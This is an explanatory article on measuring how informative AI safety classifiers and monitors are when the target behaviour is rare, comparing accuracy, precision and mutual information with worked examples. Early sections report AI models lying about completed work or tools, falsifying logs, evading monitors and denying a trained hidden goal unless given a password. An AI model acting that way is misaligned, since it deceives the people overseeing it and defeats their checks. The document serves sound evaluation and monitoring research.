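# Measuring how informative AI safety classifiers are when the target is rare: information versus accuracy

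## What a safety classifier reports and what an evaluator needs to know

An AI safety classifier is a program that takes a record of an AI system at work and reports whether a property that nobody can observe directly is present. The record may be a user's prompt, the system's answer, the reasoning it wrote before answering, or the numbers computed inside its network. The hidden property may be that an answer is deceptive, that a prompt seeks help with a cyberattack, or that an agent is sabotaging its own task. A positive result is called a flag. Developers use flags to block responses, choose conversations for human review, and help decide whether to release a model.

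Such a classifier is hard to evaluate because the property is usually rare and the evaluator usually cannot look up the truth. Deceptive responses are a small share of what current models produce, and attacks are a small share of what users send, so even a low error rate on harmless cases can produce more false flags than true ones. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much a verdict should change beliefs about the property, which is different from how often the verdict is right.

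### Probes, judges and monitors

Activation probes are the classifiers that need the least computation. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts from users seeking help with cyberattacks. The researchers ran labelled prompts through the model, saved the activations from one layer near the middle, and trained a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict the label. The probe gives each new prompt a score and flags it as harmful if the score exceeds a threshold set by the developer. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little to the total computation,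 whereas checking every conversation with a second model of similar capability could double it. Google now runs such probes in public versions of Gemini.

Small design choices determine what a probe can detect. The simplest probe averages over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long document barely affects the average. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this by scoring each token, smoothing the scores along the text and keeping the highest smoothed score.

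To use a language model as a judge, a developer gives it instructions and the material to assess, then converts its reply into a verdict. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the judge receives the question, the written reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and returns 1 for deception and 0 otherwise. The rubric excludes ordinary mistakes and deceptive plans that the evaluated model considered but rejected. It also assigns 0 when the evidence is insufficient, so the verdict alone doesn't distinguish honest answers from unclear ones.

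Developers can also combine the two methods. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and passed the remaining cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either component alone, though the error bars were wide.

A classifier that runs over a system's traffic is usually called a monitor. Some monitors take only outputs and actions as input; others also take the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes misalignment monitoring on all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for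 Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that text may lack the evidence a monitor needs. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having any such goal. The model convincingly denied the goal to a monitor that questioned it, unless the monitor supplied a password. The team therefore prefers probes, but concedes that a probe can track the wrong internal feature and fail on new kinds of text.

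### Three questions about deception

All of these classifiers label single items. Evaluators often have broader questions, and it is easy to confuse one question with another.

Whether a transcript is deceptive depends first on the definition. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 counts a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's actions or internal reasoning. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to detect the narrower category of strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They exclude errors, hallucinations, and statements that the model knows to be false but makes without deceptive intent. A coding assistant that reports running tests it never ran is deceptive under OpenAI's definition. Whether it is strategically deceptive depends on the model's beliefs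 and goals, which is why researchers dispute the labels.

An evaluator who wants to know how often a model is deceptive needs a rate, and the rates in ordinary use appear to be low. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied language-model graders to ChatGPT traffic. Per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, they found 259.1 cases of misrepresenting completed work, 206.8 of lying about tools, and 35.2 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and then acts as though it had looked something up. They caution that the graders that produced these rates may be imperfect.

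A rate also depends on the population it is measured in. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 behaved deceptively in 3.4% of runs of a test about falsifying logs when the prompt stated the goal weakly, and in 21% when it stated the goal strongly. Neither figure is GPT-5's general deception rate, and a deception rate means little without a description of the conversations it covers.

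The question *Is this model misaligned?* concerns a single fact about one model, so there is no frequency to count. In a risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", and it judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible". OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rests partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Fewer flags may mean that the model misbehaved less or that less of its misbehaviour was detected, so drawing a conclusion about the model from flags requires a separate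 argument.

### The four counts

A transcript is either deceptive or honest, and the classifier either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The classifier is right when it flags a deceptive transcript (a hit) or leaves an honest one unflagged (a correct pass). It is wrong when it leaves a deceptive transcript unflagged (a miss, or false negative) or flags an honest one (a false alarm, or false positive). A table of the four counts is called a confusion table.

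Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and a single scorer that she can run at a loose or strict threshold. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real classifier, but a 1% share is plausible because it lies between the GPT-5.4 rates above and the 2.1% of GPT-5 responses that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor flagged for deception.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
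|---|---|---|
| Hits | 900 | 500 |
| Misses | 100 | 500 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 99 |
| Correct passes | 94,050 | 98,901 |
| All flags | 5,850 | 599 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 83.5% |

The rates in the lower rows have different denominators. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of deceptive transcripts that the classifier flags, which is 900 of 1,000 at the loose threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest transcripts that it flags, 4,950 of 99,000 at that threshold. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 900 of 5,850 at that threshold. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that are deceptive. It is 1% in both columns because moving the threshold does not change the transcripts.

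Raising the threshold removes 4,851 false alarms but also loses 400 hits. A reviewer who opens every flagged transcript reads 6.5 transcripts for each deceptive one at the loose setting and about 1.2 at the strict setting, but the strict setting misses half of the deceptive transcripts.

Real scorers can be just as sensitive to the threshold setting. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, includes a probe for falsification that catches 56.8% of deceptive runs when its threshold allows flags on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allows flags on 1%. The benchmark counts hits by the run and false alarms by the turn. One way to compare detectors fairly is to hold the FPR fixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage, sets it at 1% and finds that on one large Qwen model its probe flags 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misbehaviour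 begins than a language-model monitor does.

However, both rates can change even when the classifier does not. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) shows that routine updates to the underlying model can shift a probe's FPR at an unchanged threshold, even when the probe ranks prompts about as well as before. The TPR depends on which positives the test contains. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates truthful responses almost perfectly from deception that researchers instructed, but barely separates them from deception that arose without instructions. An evaluator who tested only instructed cases would greatly overestimate the TPR in deployment.

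### From the flag back to the property

The TPR starts from deceptive transcripts and gives the share with flags. A reviewer holding a flagged transcript needs the reverse, the probability that it is deceptive given the flag. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, and with counts it is only the division that gave the precision: take all the flags and ask what share are hits. In terms of rates,

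precision = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR).

For the loose threshold this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%. The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before any verdict, the odds of deception are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by TPR divided by FPR, which is 18 at the loose threshold, giving odds of 18 to 99, and 500 at the strict one, giving 500 to 99.

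The absence of a flag is also evidence. At the loose threshold, 100 of the 94,150 unflagged transcripts are deceptive, so a pass lowers the probability of deception from 1% to about 0.1%. At the strict threshold, a pass lowers it only to 0.5%, which offers little reassurance, although flags at that threshold deserve attention.

Precision moves with the base rate even when the TPR and FPR stay where they are. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts, the loose threshold would have a precision of 94.7% instead of 15.4%. Balanced data are common in this field: Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts, split evenly between harmful and harmless, while assuming that harmful prompts are a negligible fraction of real traffic. That does their results no harm, because they measured TPR against FPR and neither depends on the mix. (Balance is not always the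 best choice for training either. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) finds that with only one to ten positive examples, adding many negatives on average beats keeping the classes equal.)

OpenAI estimated a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% for its chain-of-thought monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. If half of those conversations were deceptive, these figures would imply a false positive rate of about 20%, and a monitor with that rate would flag around a fifth of ordinary traffic. But the monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, so either the dataset was far from balanced or its honest conversations were much harder to classify than typical ones. Either way, the 81% may not hold for flags in production.

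### Uncertainty in bits

Bayes' rule gives the probability after each verdict. To say how much the verdicts accomplish overall, an evaluator also needs a measure of how uncertain she was at the start. Claude Shannon supplied one in 1948, in the paper that founded information theory. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information when it turns out to be the case. One bit is what a person learns from the toss of a fair coin. Entropy is the average over the possible outcomes, and for a property with base rate b it is

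H(b) = b × log₂(1/b) + (1 − b) × log₂(1/(1 − b)).

At a base rate of 50%, the entropy is exactly 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. At 1%, it is 0.081 bits. Learning that a transcript is deceptive then provides 6.64 bits, but only one transcript in a hundred is deceptive. Learning that one of the other ninety-nine is honest provides about 0.014 bits, because the evaluator already expected it.

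Entropy can also be read as the storage that labels need when compressed well. The true labels for 100,000 transcripts take 100,000 bits if half the transcripts are deceptive, but only about 8,080 if 1% are. At the rate Williams and colleagues found for calculator hacking, entropy falls to roughly 0.0045 bits per response. Entropy doesn't measure how much the property matters, since a rare act of sabotage may do more damage than many common minor lies.

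The starting entropy is also the most uncertainty a classifier can remove. A perfect classifier would remove all of it, which for the 100,000 transcripts in the example averages only 0.081 bits per transcript.

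## When accuracy misleads and when it does not

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Hits and correct passes both count, so

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR).

The first term comes from the deceptive transcripts and the second from the honest ones, and the base rate sets their weights. At a base rate of 1%, catching every deceptive transcript instead of none raises accuracy by only one percentage point. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 4% raises it by 0.99 points. Accuracy for a rare property therefore mostly measures how the classifier treats harmless cases. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, calls accuracy "somewhat insensitive" to the smaller class when one class greatly outnumbers the other.

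### The never-flag check

The never-flag baseline is a program that always answers "honest". Its accuracy is one minus the base rate, so it scores 99% in the worked example. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from a classifier's is enough to compare the two.

| | Accuracy at a 1% base rate | Errors per 100,000 | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 94.95% | 5,050 | 92.5% |
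| Never flag | 99% | 1,000 | 50% |
| Strict threshold | 99.40% | 599 | 74.95% |

The loose threshold is 94.95% accurate but makes five times as many errors as the program that reads nothing. The strict threshold passes the check. Its accuracy is only 0.4 points higher than that program's, but this means it makes about 40% fewer errors.

A classifier is more accurate than the baseline of never flagging exactly when its precision is above 50%. The baseline makes one error for each deceptive transcript. A classifier removes one of those errors with every hit and adds a new one with every false alarm, so it makes fewer errors overall when its hits outnumber its false alarms. Precision is 15.4% at the loose threshold and 83.5% at the strict one, so only the strict threshold beats the baseline. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) has an example that falls just short, in which a TPR of 90%,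 an FPR of 1% and a base rate of 1% make about 48% of flags correct. The accuracy of such a detector is 98.91%, compared with 99% for never flagging.

Whether a classifier beats the baseline of never flagging also depends on how common the target is where the developer uses it. If the true and false positive rates stay fixed, the loose threshold is more accurate than the baseline only when the base rate is above 5.3%, and the strict threshold only when it is above 0.2%. Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, or about 0.035%. If the strict threshold had the same true and false positive rates on those responses, its accuracy would be 99.88%, compared with 99.96% for never flagging.

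When the property is present in most cases, the baseline to beat is a program that always answers "present". In general, the baseline is whichever constant answer is most accurate. *Two Information-Theoretic Tools to Assess the Performance of Multi-class Classifiers*, by Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, describes a well-known case from speech recognition. Silence can make up 40 to 60% of a recording, so a recogniser that always outputs "silence" is "quite accurate but useless".

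Developers still deploy classifiers without first checking them against simple baselines. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, combined three detectors of AI-generated images into one system and tested it against simple controls only after deploying it. The system was 94.7% accurate on 2,000 pictures of faces. On a second set of 80 screenshots, 50 of them real, it was 50% accurate, whereas calling every screenshot real would have been 62.5% accurate. Eighty images are too few to show that the system is worse than guessing, and the researchers claim only that they cannot distinguish it from chance. Without the baseline, a reader might have taken 50% for a weak but positive result.

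### Why a balanced test reverses the order

The last column of the table shows a different problem. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts, the loose threshold beats the strict one by more than 17 points of accuracy. At the 1% base rate it loses by 4.5, although the scorer is the same. Balancing the test set has the same effect as counting each missed deception at the 1% base rate as 99 false alarms, so it favours the threshold that misses fewer. The two thresholds are equally accurate at a base rate of about 10.9%, with the strict one more accurate below that and the loose one above.

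Real detectors behave in the same way. The 94.7% that Singh and colleagues measured on faces was also, to four decimal places, the accuracy of the best single detector in their system. Each was right on 81 images that the other got wrong, so a statistical test found no difference between them. But the single detector wrongly flagged 7 of the 1,000 real faces, and the combined system wrongly flagged 66. If only 1% of images were synthetic, those rates would give the single detector a precision of 57% and an accuracy of 99.2%. The combined system would have a precision of 13% and an accuracy of 93.4%, far below the baseline. (Both sets of figures probably flatter the detectors. The researchers discovered that the real and synthetic faces had different compression settings, enough to separate them without looking at the picture.)

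The accuracy ranking of language models used as judges can also reverse when the target becomes rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a range of models on picking out fabricated citations from a list in which slightly over half were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the valid ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% and wrongly flagged 5.0%. Opus was therefore about 88% accurate on the test and Gemini about 69%. If only 2% of the citations were fabricated, Opus would be about 85% accurate and Gemini about 94%, both below the 98% accuracy of never flagging anything. A crude program that only looks up each paper's identifier, and catches about a fifth of the fabrications, would edge ahead of both models because it rarely flags anything.

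Ferrer points out that an evaluator can still use a balanced test set by keeping the error rates measured on each class and putting the class shares expected in deployment into the formula. This removes the distortion caused by the test set's class mix, but it relies on the substantial assumption that the TPR and FPR carry over to deployment. Readers can't make this correction if a published accuracy comes without the two rates or the counts behind them.

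### Axelsson and the base-rate fallacy

Computer security researchers met this problem long before anyone built deception probes. Intrusion detection systems read network logs and raise an alarm when they find signs of an attack, which is almost the same job as a monitor's. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate limits these systems' usefulness much more than their ability to recognise attacks does.

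The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, applied to a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber sick people by roughly a hundred to one.

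Accuracy does not reflect this, since a test that is equally accurate on both classes has the same accuracy in every population. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human-written ones. As the AI-written share drops from half to 1%, the detector's accuracy stays at 95% while its precision falls from 95% to about 16%.

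For his main argument Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, which produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. He calculated precision for several detectors:

| Share of intrusive records detected | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
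| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Losing almost a third of the detections lowers precision by eight points, while a hundredfold rise in the false positive rate makes nearly every alarm false. The detector in the last row is 99.9% accurate, but a system that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate.

Axelsson based his standard for an acceptable detector on how many false alarms the person reading them would tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false, though nobody had run such experiments in computer security. At that rate, a detector is also only as accurate as one that never flags anything. Several detectors of the period had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high to meet this standard, while the best of those that looked for known attack patterns came close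 to meeting it.

He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and it depends on what one counts. He treated ten log records as one event because an intrusion typically touched about ten. Anyone who monitors an AI agent faces the same choice, since a single deceptive run may contain hundreds of harmless steps, and a false positive rate that is tolerable per run may be far too high per step. But his conclusion has held up well. Kim and colleagues reached it again for citation checkers, where a person has to review every flag, so the false positive rate determines whether a venue can use the tool.

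Changes in precision are hard to observe in practice because the people who use a detector seldom learn which of its flags were wrong. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) describes a case in finance where the flags could be checked. A program scanned the price of US stock-index futures for sudden jumps in order to date economic announcements, and official calendars showed which of the detected announcements had really happened. The paper compares the program's results on three sets of candidate dates. Precision was necessarily 100% when every candidate was a real announcement, 91% when 82% were real, and 18.3% when 10.5% were real.

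Averaging the program's validation results on the first two sets would have led someone to expect 95.5% precision on the third. Bayes' rule gave 17.7%, very close to the actual precision, but this was not a pure forecast because the calculation used the detection rate from the third set. The program had a very high false positive rate, about 36%, which the first set could not have revealed because it contained no negatives. Testing a safety classifier mainly on known bad behaviour risks missing a high false positive rate for the same reason.

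### Where accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is still the best metric for choosing a classifier when both kinds of error are equally harmful and the test set has the base rate of deployment, or has been reweighted to match it. If each wrong verdict counts as a loss of one unit and each correct verdict as no loss, the average loss per transcript is the share of wrong verdicts, which is one minus the accuracy. The most accurate classifier therefore has the lowest expected loss, and a metric that ranks the classifiers differently will sometimes pick one with a higher loss.

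Automatic labelling can come close to these conditions. If a researcher wants to tag 100,000 transcripts as deceptive or honest, and every wrong tag is equally harmful, she should use the strict threshold, which produces 599 wrong tags, rather than the loose one, which produces 5,050. Using no classifier would also be better than using the loose threshold, despite its 90% detection rate.

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) make a stronger case for measures of this type. They argue from decision theory that any metric for choosing between classifiers must be a weighted sum of the four counts, with weights that reflect the value of each outcome in the application. Accuracy meets this requirement because it gives equal weight to hits and correct passes and no weight to errors. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the property once the verdict is known. It fails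 the requirement because the effect of one extra hit on it depends on all the other counts. I can't refute this argument when the verdict alone determines the action and the value of each outcome is known.

In safety work, the condition that usually fails is that missed detections and false alarms are equally bad. Missing an act of sabotage is much worse than wasting a minute of a reviewer's time, but ranking monitors by accuracy treats the two errors as equal.

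### Fewer errors or more information

Even when both kinds of error are equally bad, a classifier that makes fewer errors may give less information about the cases it judges. The *mutual_info* documentation page for the Python library sdt-metrics includes a small example that Hanna Wallach devised in 2006. Three classifiers each judge 100 cases, 90 of which have the target property.

| | A | B | C |
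|---|---|---|---|
| Property present, verdict "present" | 90 | 80 | 78 |
| Property present, verdict "absent" | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Property absent, verdict "present" | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Property absent, verdict "absent" | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.269 bits | 0.250 bits |

Classifier A always answers "present". It ties for the highest accuracy, and its verdicts carry no information because anyone could have written them down in advance. (The library prints 0.187 and 0.174 for B and C, which are the same quantities calculated with natural logarithms.)

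When C outputs "present", the property is certainly there. When it outputs "absent", 12 of the 22 cases still have the property, so "present" remains the better guess. Someone who only wants to make as few errors as possible should therefore ignore C and guess "present" every time, as A does, which makes her right in 90 cases instead of 88. But C is still informative, because its output changes her probability for the property from 90% to either 100% or 55%. The cases B marks "absent" split evenly, so either guess does equally well there, and B is exactly as accurate as A.

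The loose threshold is in the same position as C. A flag raises the probability of deception from 1% to 15.4%, but a flagged transcript is still more likely to be honest than deceptive. If the evaluator must give a final answer from that flag alone, and both errors are equally bad, she should answer "honest". The flag is valuable if she can look further. Suppose a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. A transcript that both checks flag has about a 77% probability of being deceptive, so the first flag now affects her answer. Accuracy does not reflect this value, because it counts only whether each verdict was right when taken as final.

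Mutual information can also mislead, because it stays the same when all of a classifier's verdicts are reversed. In *Derivations of Normalized Mutual Information in Binary Classifications*, Wang and Hu (2007) compared six hypothetical classifiers on 100 cases, half of them positive, by the share of the initial uncertainty that each removes. Two with an accuracy of 70% removed 14.7% and 12.5%. The most informative removed 29.6% but had an accuracy of 20%, so reversing its verdicts would raise its accuracy to 80%. An evaluator who saw only its mutual information could deploy it without reversing them. Wang and Hu therefore recommend checking accuracy as well, and reversing the verdicts if it is below one half. That rule works for their balanced data, but when the property is rare, false alarms alone can push accuracy below one half. The evaluator should then compare the TPR with the FPR instead,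 and reverse the verdicts only if the TPR is lower.

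## Calculating mutual information from the four counts

An evaluator who has the four counts can calculate how much the verdicts reduce her uncertainty about deception. She could compare the entropy of the property before and after each verdict, but the sum is quicker if she starts from the flag:

I(property; flag) = H(flag) − H(flag | property).

H(flag) is the entropy of the verdict, or the uncertainty about whether the classifier will flag the next transcript. H(flag | property) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known whether the transcript is deceptive. Some remains because the classifier makes mistakes. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which measures how much the verdict depends on whether the transcript is deceptive.

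Mutual information can be calculated as H(property) − H(property | flag) or as H(flag) − H(flag | property). Learning the property and then the flag resolves H(property) + H(flag | property) bits of uncertainty, and learning them in the opposite order resolves H(flag) + H(property | flag). Either order ends with the same knowledge, so the two sums are equal, and rearranging them shows that the two formulas are equal too.

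### The two thresholds step by step

At a 1% base rate, the loose threshold flags 90% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones. The share of all transcripts that it flags is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585.

The entropy formula for a yes-or-no variable then gives H(flag) = H(0.0585) = 0.3215 bits. For a transcript known to be deceptive, the chance of a flag is 90%, which leaves H(0.90) = 0.4690 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. For one known to be honest, the chance is 5%, which leaves H(0.05) = 0.2864 bits. Weighting these by how common each kind is gives

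H(flag | property) = 0.01 × 0.4690 + 0.99 × 0.2864 = 0.2882 bits.

The mutual information for the loose threshold is 0.3215 − 0.2882 = 0.0332 bits per transcript (the last digit comes from the unrounded figures). A perfect classifier would provide 0.0808 bits, the property's full entropy, so the loose threshold removes 41% of the initial uncertainty. For the strict threshold, the same steps give 0.0528 − 0.0213 = 0.0315 bits, or 39%.

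Compression makes these small numbers concrete. The true labels for 100,000 transcripts take about 8,080 bits to store. Someone who already has the loose threshold's verdicts needs only about 4,760 more bits to recover the labels, about 3,320 fewer than without the verdicts.

The evaluator can also calculate mutual information directly from the counts. For each of the four outcomes, she estimates how many cases would occur by chance if flags had nothing to do with deception, takes log₂ of the actual count divided by the expected count, and multiplies by the actual count. An outcome that never occurs contributes zero. The loose threshold has 900 hits, compared with 58.5 expected by chance, and these contribute +3,549 bits. The 100 misses contribute −323, the 4,950 false alarms −1,121, and the correct passes +1,219. The four contributions add up to 3,324 bits for 100,000 transcripts, or 0.0332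 bits per transcript.

### How the base rate changes the ranking

The loose threshold has a slight lead at 1%. Its lead is very large on a balanced test set, and it falls behind when deception is rarer:

| Base rate | Available | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.62 bits (62%) | 0.31 bits (31%) |
| 1% | 0.0808 bits | 0.0332 bits (41%) | 0.0315 bits (39%) |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 bits | 0.0034 bits (30%) | 0.0038 bits (34%) |

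The two thresholds are equally informative at a base rate of about 0.6% and equally accurate at about 10.9%. Between those base rates, the strict threshold makes fewer errors while the loose one gives more information, so the choice depends on whether the evaluator wants accuracy or information. A gap as small as the one at 1% could come from sampling error in the measured rates.

Raw bits are a poor way to compare results across base rates. At the loose threshold, information falls almost nineteenfold from the first row to the second, although the classifier is the same. A classifier that correctly labels two-thirds of each class in a balanced test set provides 0.082 bits per case, slightly more than a perfect classifier provides at a 1% base rate.

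### The evidence in one verdict

Mutual information is an average over all the verdicts, and most of those are passes on honest transcripts. A reviewer looking at one flagged transcript needs to know the strength of that flag. Its evidence for deception, in bits, is

log₂(TPR / FPR).

A flag has the value log₂(TPR / FPR), which is log₂(18) = 4.2 bits at the loose threshold and log₂(500) = 9.0 bits at the strict one. A pass has the value log₂((1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)), which is −3.2 bits at the loose threshold and −1.0 bits at the strict one. The minus sign means that a pass is evidence for honesty.

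A verdict's bits of evidence add to the base-2 logarithm of the odds of deception, which is zero at even odds. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 and their logarithm is −6.6. A single loose flag raises it to −2.5, so honesty is still more likely, and a single strict flag raises it to +2.3. Two loose flags with independent errors raise it to +1.7. Unlike mutual information, the evidence in a verdict does not depend on the base rate as long as the true and false positive rates stay fixed.

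The quantity predates the measures that computer scientists built on it. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, traces it to the philosopher C. S. Peirce and, independently, to Alan Turing, possibly working with I. J. Good. Good and Card applied it to medical diagnosis in 1971 under the name "weight of evidence".

Benish also describes a different measure for one result, called relative entropy. It takes the probabilities before and after the result and averages the change in log₂ probability over the two possible states, using the later probabilities as weights. For a loose flag at a 1% base rate it is

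0.154 × log₂(0.154 / 0.01) + 0.846 × log₂(0.846 / 0.99) = 0.415 bits.

Relative entropy measures how far the result moved the evaluator's beliefs, so it depends on where they started. Its average over all verdicts is the mutual information, which makes it possible to see where a classifier's information comes from:

| Verdict | Share of transcripts | Probability of deception afterwards | Evidence for deception | Relative entropy | Total per 100,000 transcripts |
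|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose flag | 5.85% | 15.4% | +4.2 bits | 0.415 bits | 2,428 bits |
| Loose pass | 94.15% | 0.1% | −3.2 bits | 0.0095 bits | 896 bits |
| Strict flag | 0.60% | 83.5% | +9.0 bits | 4.90 bits | 2,936 bits |
| Strict pass | 99.40% | 0.5% | −1.0 bits | 0.0022 bits | 219 bits |

A flag at the strict threshold shifts beliefs about twelve times as far as a flag at the loose threshold but occurs about a tenth as often, so the averages are close. Passes provide more than a quarter of the information at the loose threshold, but only 7% at the strict one.

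The change in entropy can be a misleading measure of a single verdict, because an informative verdict can raise entropy or leave it unchanged. A loose flag raises the evaluator's entropy from 0.08 to 0.62 bits, because she was almost sure that the transcript was honest and now she isn't. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* describes a similar objection from 1990 by Asch and colleagues, who imagined a positive test that raises the probability of disease from 10% to 90%. Entropy is the same at both probabilities, so the test appeared to provide no information, and they concluded that information theory was flawed. But they had calculated the change in entropy for one result, which is only a component of mutual information. The relative entropy of the same result is 2.5 bits, and because the result multiplies the odds of disease by 81, it provides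 log₂(81) = 6.3 bits of evidence for disease.

The evidence from single verdicts also explains why the strict threshold is more informative than the loose one when deception is very rare. Mutual information is then close to the base rate multiplied by the average evidence from a verdict on a deceptive transcript. The loose threshold flags nine deceptive transcripts in ten, for an average of 0.9 × 4.2 − 0.1 × 3.2, or about 3.4 bits. The strict threshold flags only half, but each flag provides so much more evidence that the average is higher, at 0.5 × 9.0 − 0.5 × 1.0, or about 4.0 bits.

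### Medical tests

Doctors, like the evaluator, have only a fallible test for something they can't observe, in their case a disease. Benish recounts that in 1973, while evaluating X-ray systems, Metz, Goodenough and Rossmann published the formula for a test's mutual information in terms of prevalence, true positive rate and false positive rate. They also suggested judging a test by the most information it provides at any threshold.

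Benish applies the measure to deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot, usually in the leg, that can be fatal if it travels to the lungs. In a study of 1,057 patients, 190 had a clot, so the entropy was 0.680 bits. Doctors had two sources of evidence. A clinical index sorted patients into low, moderate and high risk, and provided 0.111 bits. A blood test for a protein called d-dimer provided 0.125 bits. Together they provided 0.197 bits, less than the sum of the two, because they partly duplicated each other. That is 29% of the uncertainty. Two monitors that catch the same deceptive transcripts would overlap in the same way, so an evaluator can't add up their separate scores. (The total can also exceed the sum. Benish constructs a case in which two tests provide 0.281 and 0.083 bits alone and 0.424 together.)

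On average these tests leave most of the uncertainty, yet they are good at ruling out a clot. A low index combined with a negative blood test lowers the probability from 18% to 0.9%, which provides 0.229 of the 0.286 bits needed to exclude a clot with certainty. A high index alone provides only 0.323 of the 2.476 bits needed to confirm one with certainty. The average of 0.197 bits does not show this difference, so a doctor choosing when to use the tests also needs the figures for the separate results. An evaluator choosing between flags that justify an investigation and passes that justify reassurance needs them too.

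### Intrusion detection capability

Dividing mutual information by the entropy of the property gives the normalised figures of 41% and 39%. Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006) proposed this ratio in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* as a single score for systems that detect attacks on computer networks, and called it intrusion detection capability, or C_ID.

Suppose one setting of a detector catches 80% of attacks with a false positive rate of 10%, and another catches 90% with a rate of 20%. The rates alone don't show which setting is better. A curve of one rate against the other shows every setting but not which is best, and the area under that curve averages over settings that nobody will use. Expected cost would identify the better setting, but Gu and colleagues thought that security teams could only guess at the costs. They wanted a score that didn't require such guesses but still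 depended on both error rates, the reliability of alarms and passes, and the base rate. Since a detector's output should reduce uncertainty about whether an attack is happening, they used the share of uncertainty removed as the score.

One of their examples shows how this differs from ranking by precision. Both detectors face a base rate of 1 in 100,000:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
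| True positive rate | 99% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 0.49% | 0.7% |
| C_ID | 0.487 | 0.337 |

Precision favours the second detector although it misses thirty times as many attacks. C_ID favours the first.

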